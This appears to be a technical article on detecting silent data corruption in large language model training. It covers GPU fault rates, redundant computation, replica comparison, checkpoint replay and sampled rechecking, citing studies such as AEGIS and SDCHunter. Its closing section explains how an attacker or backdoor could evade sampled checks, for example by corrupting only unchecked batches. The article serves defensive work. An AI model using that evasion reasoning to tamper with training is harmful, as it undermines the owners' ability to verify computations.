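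More testing has not solved the problem. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's fleet causes silent corruption. At that rate, a new cluster of 16,000 chips would include about 16 bad ones.

Large training runs use enough chips to encounter such faults regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, close to the other two rates. Only three of the 18 incidents caused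 a visible failure, so Meta's count of interruptions may be well below its true number of incidents.

### What the faults do to training

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on each of them and on a healthy machine. The software was fully reproducible, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

The errors were uneven, and one machine made none in its first 450 training steps. Each training step computes a gradient, which determines how to adjust the weights. When both machines started a step with the same weights, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. When the researchers let errors accumulate, the weights drifted away from their correct values while the loss, the usual measure of progress, looked normal.

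This drift seems mostly harmless. Models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines did about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the training data had come in a different order. But on one task, the loss spiked on three machines. It recovered on two of them, but on the third the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91% for the healthy machine's model.

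Operators often watch for infinities and invalid numbers, but these made up only about 1% of the corrupted values in a GPU fault study, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Checking for them could catch a larger share of incidents, because one incident can corrupt many values.

### Making correct runs agree

Two correct runs can give different results because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. On a GPU, many threads may add to the same total in whatever order they finish. The software may also pick a different kernel on each run. In a large cluster, a failed network card can change the order in which GPUs combine their results.

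These differences can hide a fault. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SDCs in the Wild* that moving a training job from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

ByteDance makes its training reproducible by fixing the random seeds, the choice of kernels and the order of communication. Its engineers also rewrote kernels whose results depended on thread timing. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. The 0.01% figure covers only training and doesn't include the engineers' work. Reproducibility may slow inference more than training, because an inference service processes a varying number of requests together, which can change the order of additions.

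Ordinary software sometimes gives reproducible results already. Khosla repeated 44 test calculations on one GPU and got identical results every time, but he warns against assuming the same for other hardware or software versions. It is therefore safest to repeat a calculation on the same GPU model with the same software.

### Running a step twice

The simplest method is to run every step on two chips and compare the results. This detects any error in the output unless both chips make the same mistake, but it doubles the amount of computation. If the results differ, a third run is needed to tell which one is wrong.

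Repeating the step on the same chip is easier to arrange but can miss a consistent fault. Meta's bad core returned 0 for 1.1⁵³ every time, so a second run would have given the same wrong answer. The GPU faults at ByteDance were less consistent. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong.

AEGIS checks for errors using computation that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of the first result with a fingerprint of the second. It also computes checksums on a sample of other operations and reruns suspicious ones while the GPU is waiting for other GPUs.

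AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86%. Fingerprint comparisons found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. Other checks later found one faulty GPU that AEGIS had missed because the error occurred in a part of the model it didn't cover.

*TrainSDC* (2026) describes another partial approach, which repeats some of the attention calculation, checks for unusual values and replays a suspicious step before updating the weights. In tests with artificial faults on two small models, it detected 71% and 63% of faults in the forward pass, but 41–43% of those that changed only ten values. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

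For models already in use, Huang and colleagues suggest generating only the first output token twice, because faults at that point are especially harmful. Both copies would use the same stored results from processing the prompt, so an error in those results would affect both.

### Comparing replicas

A large training job usually runs many replicas of the model, each on its own group of GPUs. The replicas have the same weights but process different data, so their gradients normally differ even when nothing is wrong.

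Ma and colleagues propose adding a shadow replica. At each step, it processes the same data as one of the regular replicas, and the system compares their gradients. The comparison has to happen before the replicas combine their gradients, because afterwards they all share the same error. With 100 regular replicas, the shadow would add about 1% to the hardware and check each replica once every 100 steps on average. It would soon find a chip that often produces errors but could easily miss one that rarely does.

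Ma and colleagues did not build this system, though they say Google used a similar idea on spare machines while training Gemini.

### Replaying from a checkpoint

Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume. If something looks wrong later, the operator can return to the checkpoint and repeat the same steps with the same data. SDCHunter, the system that Zheng and colleagues built at ByteDance, does this in two stages:

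1. It divides the replicas into two halves, gives both halves the same data and replays fewer than 100 steps. It hashes the values that pass between parts of the model and looks for a mismatch. If it can't tell which side is wrong, it runs another replica on spare healthy machines.
2. It removes the suspect group so that training can resume, then replays the faulty step on that group and on a healthy one. The first value that differs identifies the bad GPU.

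The first stage gets training running again within an hour, and the second takes less than another hour. The hashing adds 1.1–3.9% to the running time. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs in production, and it detected 91% of artificial faults in tests. Zheng and colleagues also report that it detected every confirmed faulty GPU in their production data, but that data would not include faulty GPUs that nobody had found.

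SDCHunter's main weakness is that it starts only after a warning sign, such as a crash or a loss spike. Most of the incidents that Lei and colleagues found at the same company had no such sign.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ByteRobust, which replays the work on two different groupings of the machines to find a faulty one. Suppose 100 machines form a 10 × 10 grid and are grouped by row in one replay and by column in the other. If row 3 and column 7 fail, the faulty machine is where they cross. This works only if the fault recurs in both replays.

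Many faults don't recur readily. Among the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed as faulty, the share of replays that went wrong ranged from 100% down to 0.000001%. If an error recurs with probability *p*, an operator needs about 3/*p* replays for a 95% chance of seeing it, or about 300 replays when *p* is 1%. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when only 0.01% of replays reproduce the fault, finding the faulty GPU by ordinary replay would take almost three times as much computing as the entire training run.

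Checking the output of every kernel made training take nearly eight times as long. Heavy monitoring can also hide the fault. On two GPUs, it made errors less frequent, apparently because it changed the timing.

An operator can also replay a step just to repair the damage from an error. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) recomputed the latest training step whenever their detector raised an alarm. This limited the harm from artificial faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Recomputing leaves a defective chip in place, so the error may return.

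### Testing machines between jobs

Cloud providers test machines when they install them and again when a customer returns them. Ma and colleagues describe tests of communication and arithmetic, followed by a small training run with known correct results. Such tests don't slow down a customer's job, but they keep the machine out of use. Lei and colleagues say a thorough set of vendor tests can take more than eight hours to find one faulty GPU.

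Chips need repeated testing because they wear out. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year.

The tests also miss many chips that are already faulty. Standard tools detected 20–30% of the faulty GPUs in the SDCHunter comparison and two of eight faulty machines in the AEGIS study. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about 70% and attribute the difference to the strict tests their own machines had already passed. Some GPUs fail only on particular operations or ranges of numbers, which a general test may never try. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the same fault returned a month later.

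### Checking a sample

An operator who can't afford to repeat everything can recompute a random sample on another machine. If a chip corrupts every batch and the operator rechecks 1% of them, the chance of noticing within 300 batches is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

More generally, if the operator checks a share *s* of batches and the chip corrupts a share *f*, the chance of noticing within *n* batches is

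1 − (1 − *sf*)^*n*.

This assumes that the faults strike at random and that the second machine is correct. The table uses *s* = 1%.

| Batches corrupted | Chance of noticing within 300 batches | Batches needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | About 3 million |
| One batch, once | 1% | Never reached |

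An operator who rechecks a random 1% of batches will miss an average of 99 corrupted batches before catching one, however rare the fault. That may be acceptable for a failing chip, since most of its errors do little harm, but it is much less acceptable when one wrong result could be serious. To have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who corrupts only one batch, the operator would have to recheck 95% of all batches.

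### When repetition stops an attacker

Some attacks keep causing errors, which makes them easier to catch. The altered instruction in the GPUBreach attack spoiled every calculation that used it, so checking even a small sample of calculations would probably reveal it quickly. A backdoor is much harder to catch, because it affects only the batches that contain its trigger.

The two copies must also run under independent control. An administrator who controls both could make the same change to each, or alter the program that compares them. SDCHunter relies on at least one replica being healthy, which is reasonable for worn-out chips but not when an attacker controls the whole cluster.

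If both copies of a model load the same corrupted weights, they will produce the same wrong answer, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Each copy still needs its own checks on the weights, both at loading and afterwards.

The operator of the main machine must not know in advance which batches the owner will check, or an attacker could compute those correctly and tamper with the rest. The owner should therefore collect the results first and then choose at random which batches to check. The comparison should also be exact, because a rounding tolerance would let small changes go undetected, as it does with checksums.

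Having a second company run the checks makes the weights easier to steal, because another operator has a copy. A model's owner could avoid this by running the checks on its own hardware. Rechecking 1% of the batches takes about 1% as much computing as the main service, although the checking machine still needs enough memory for the whole model.
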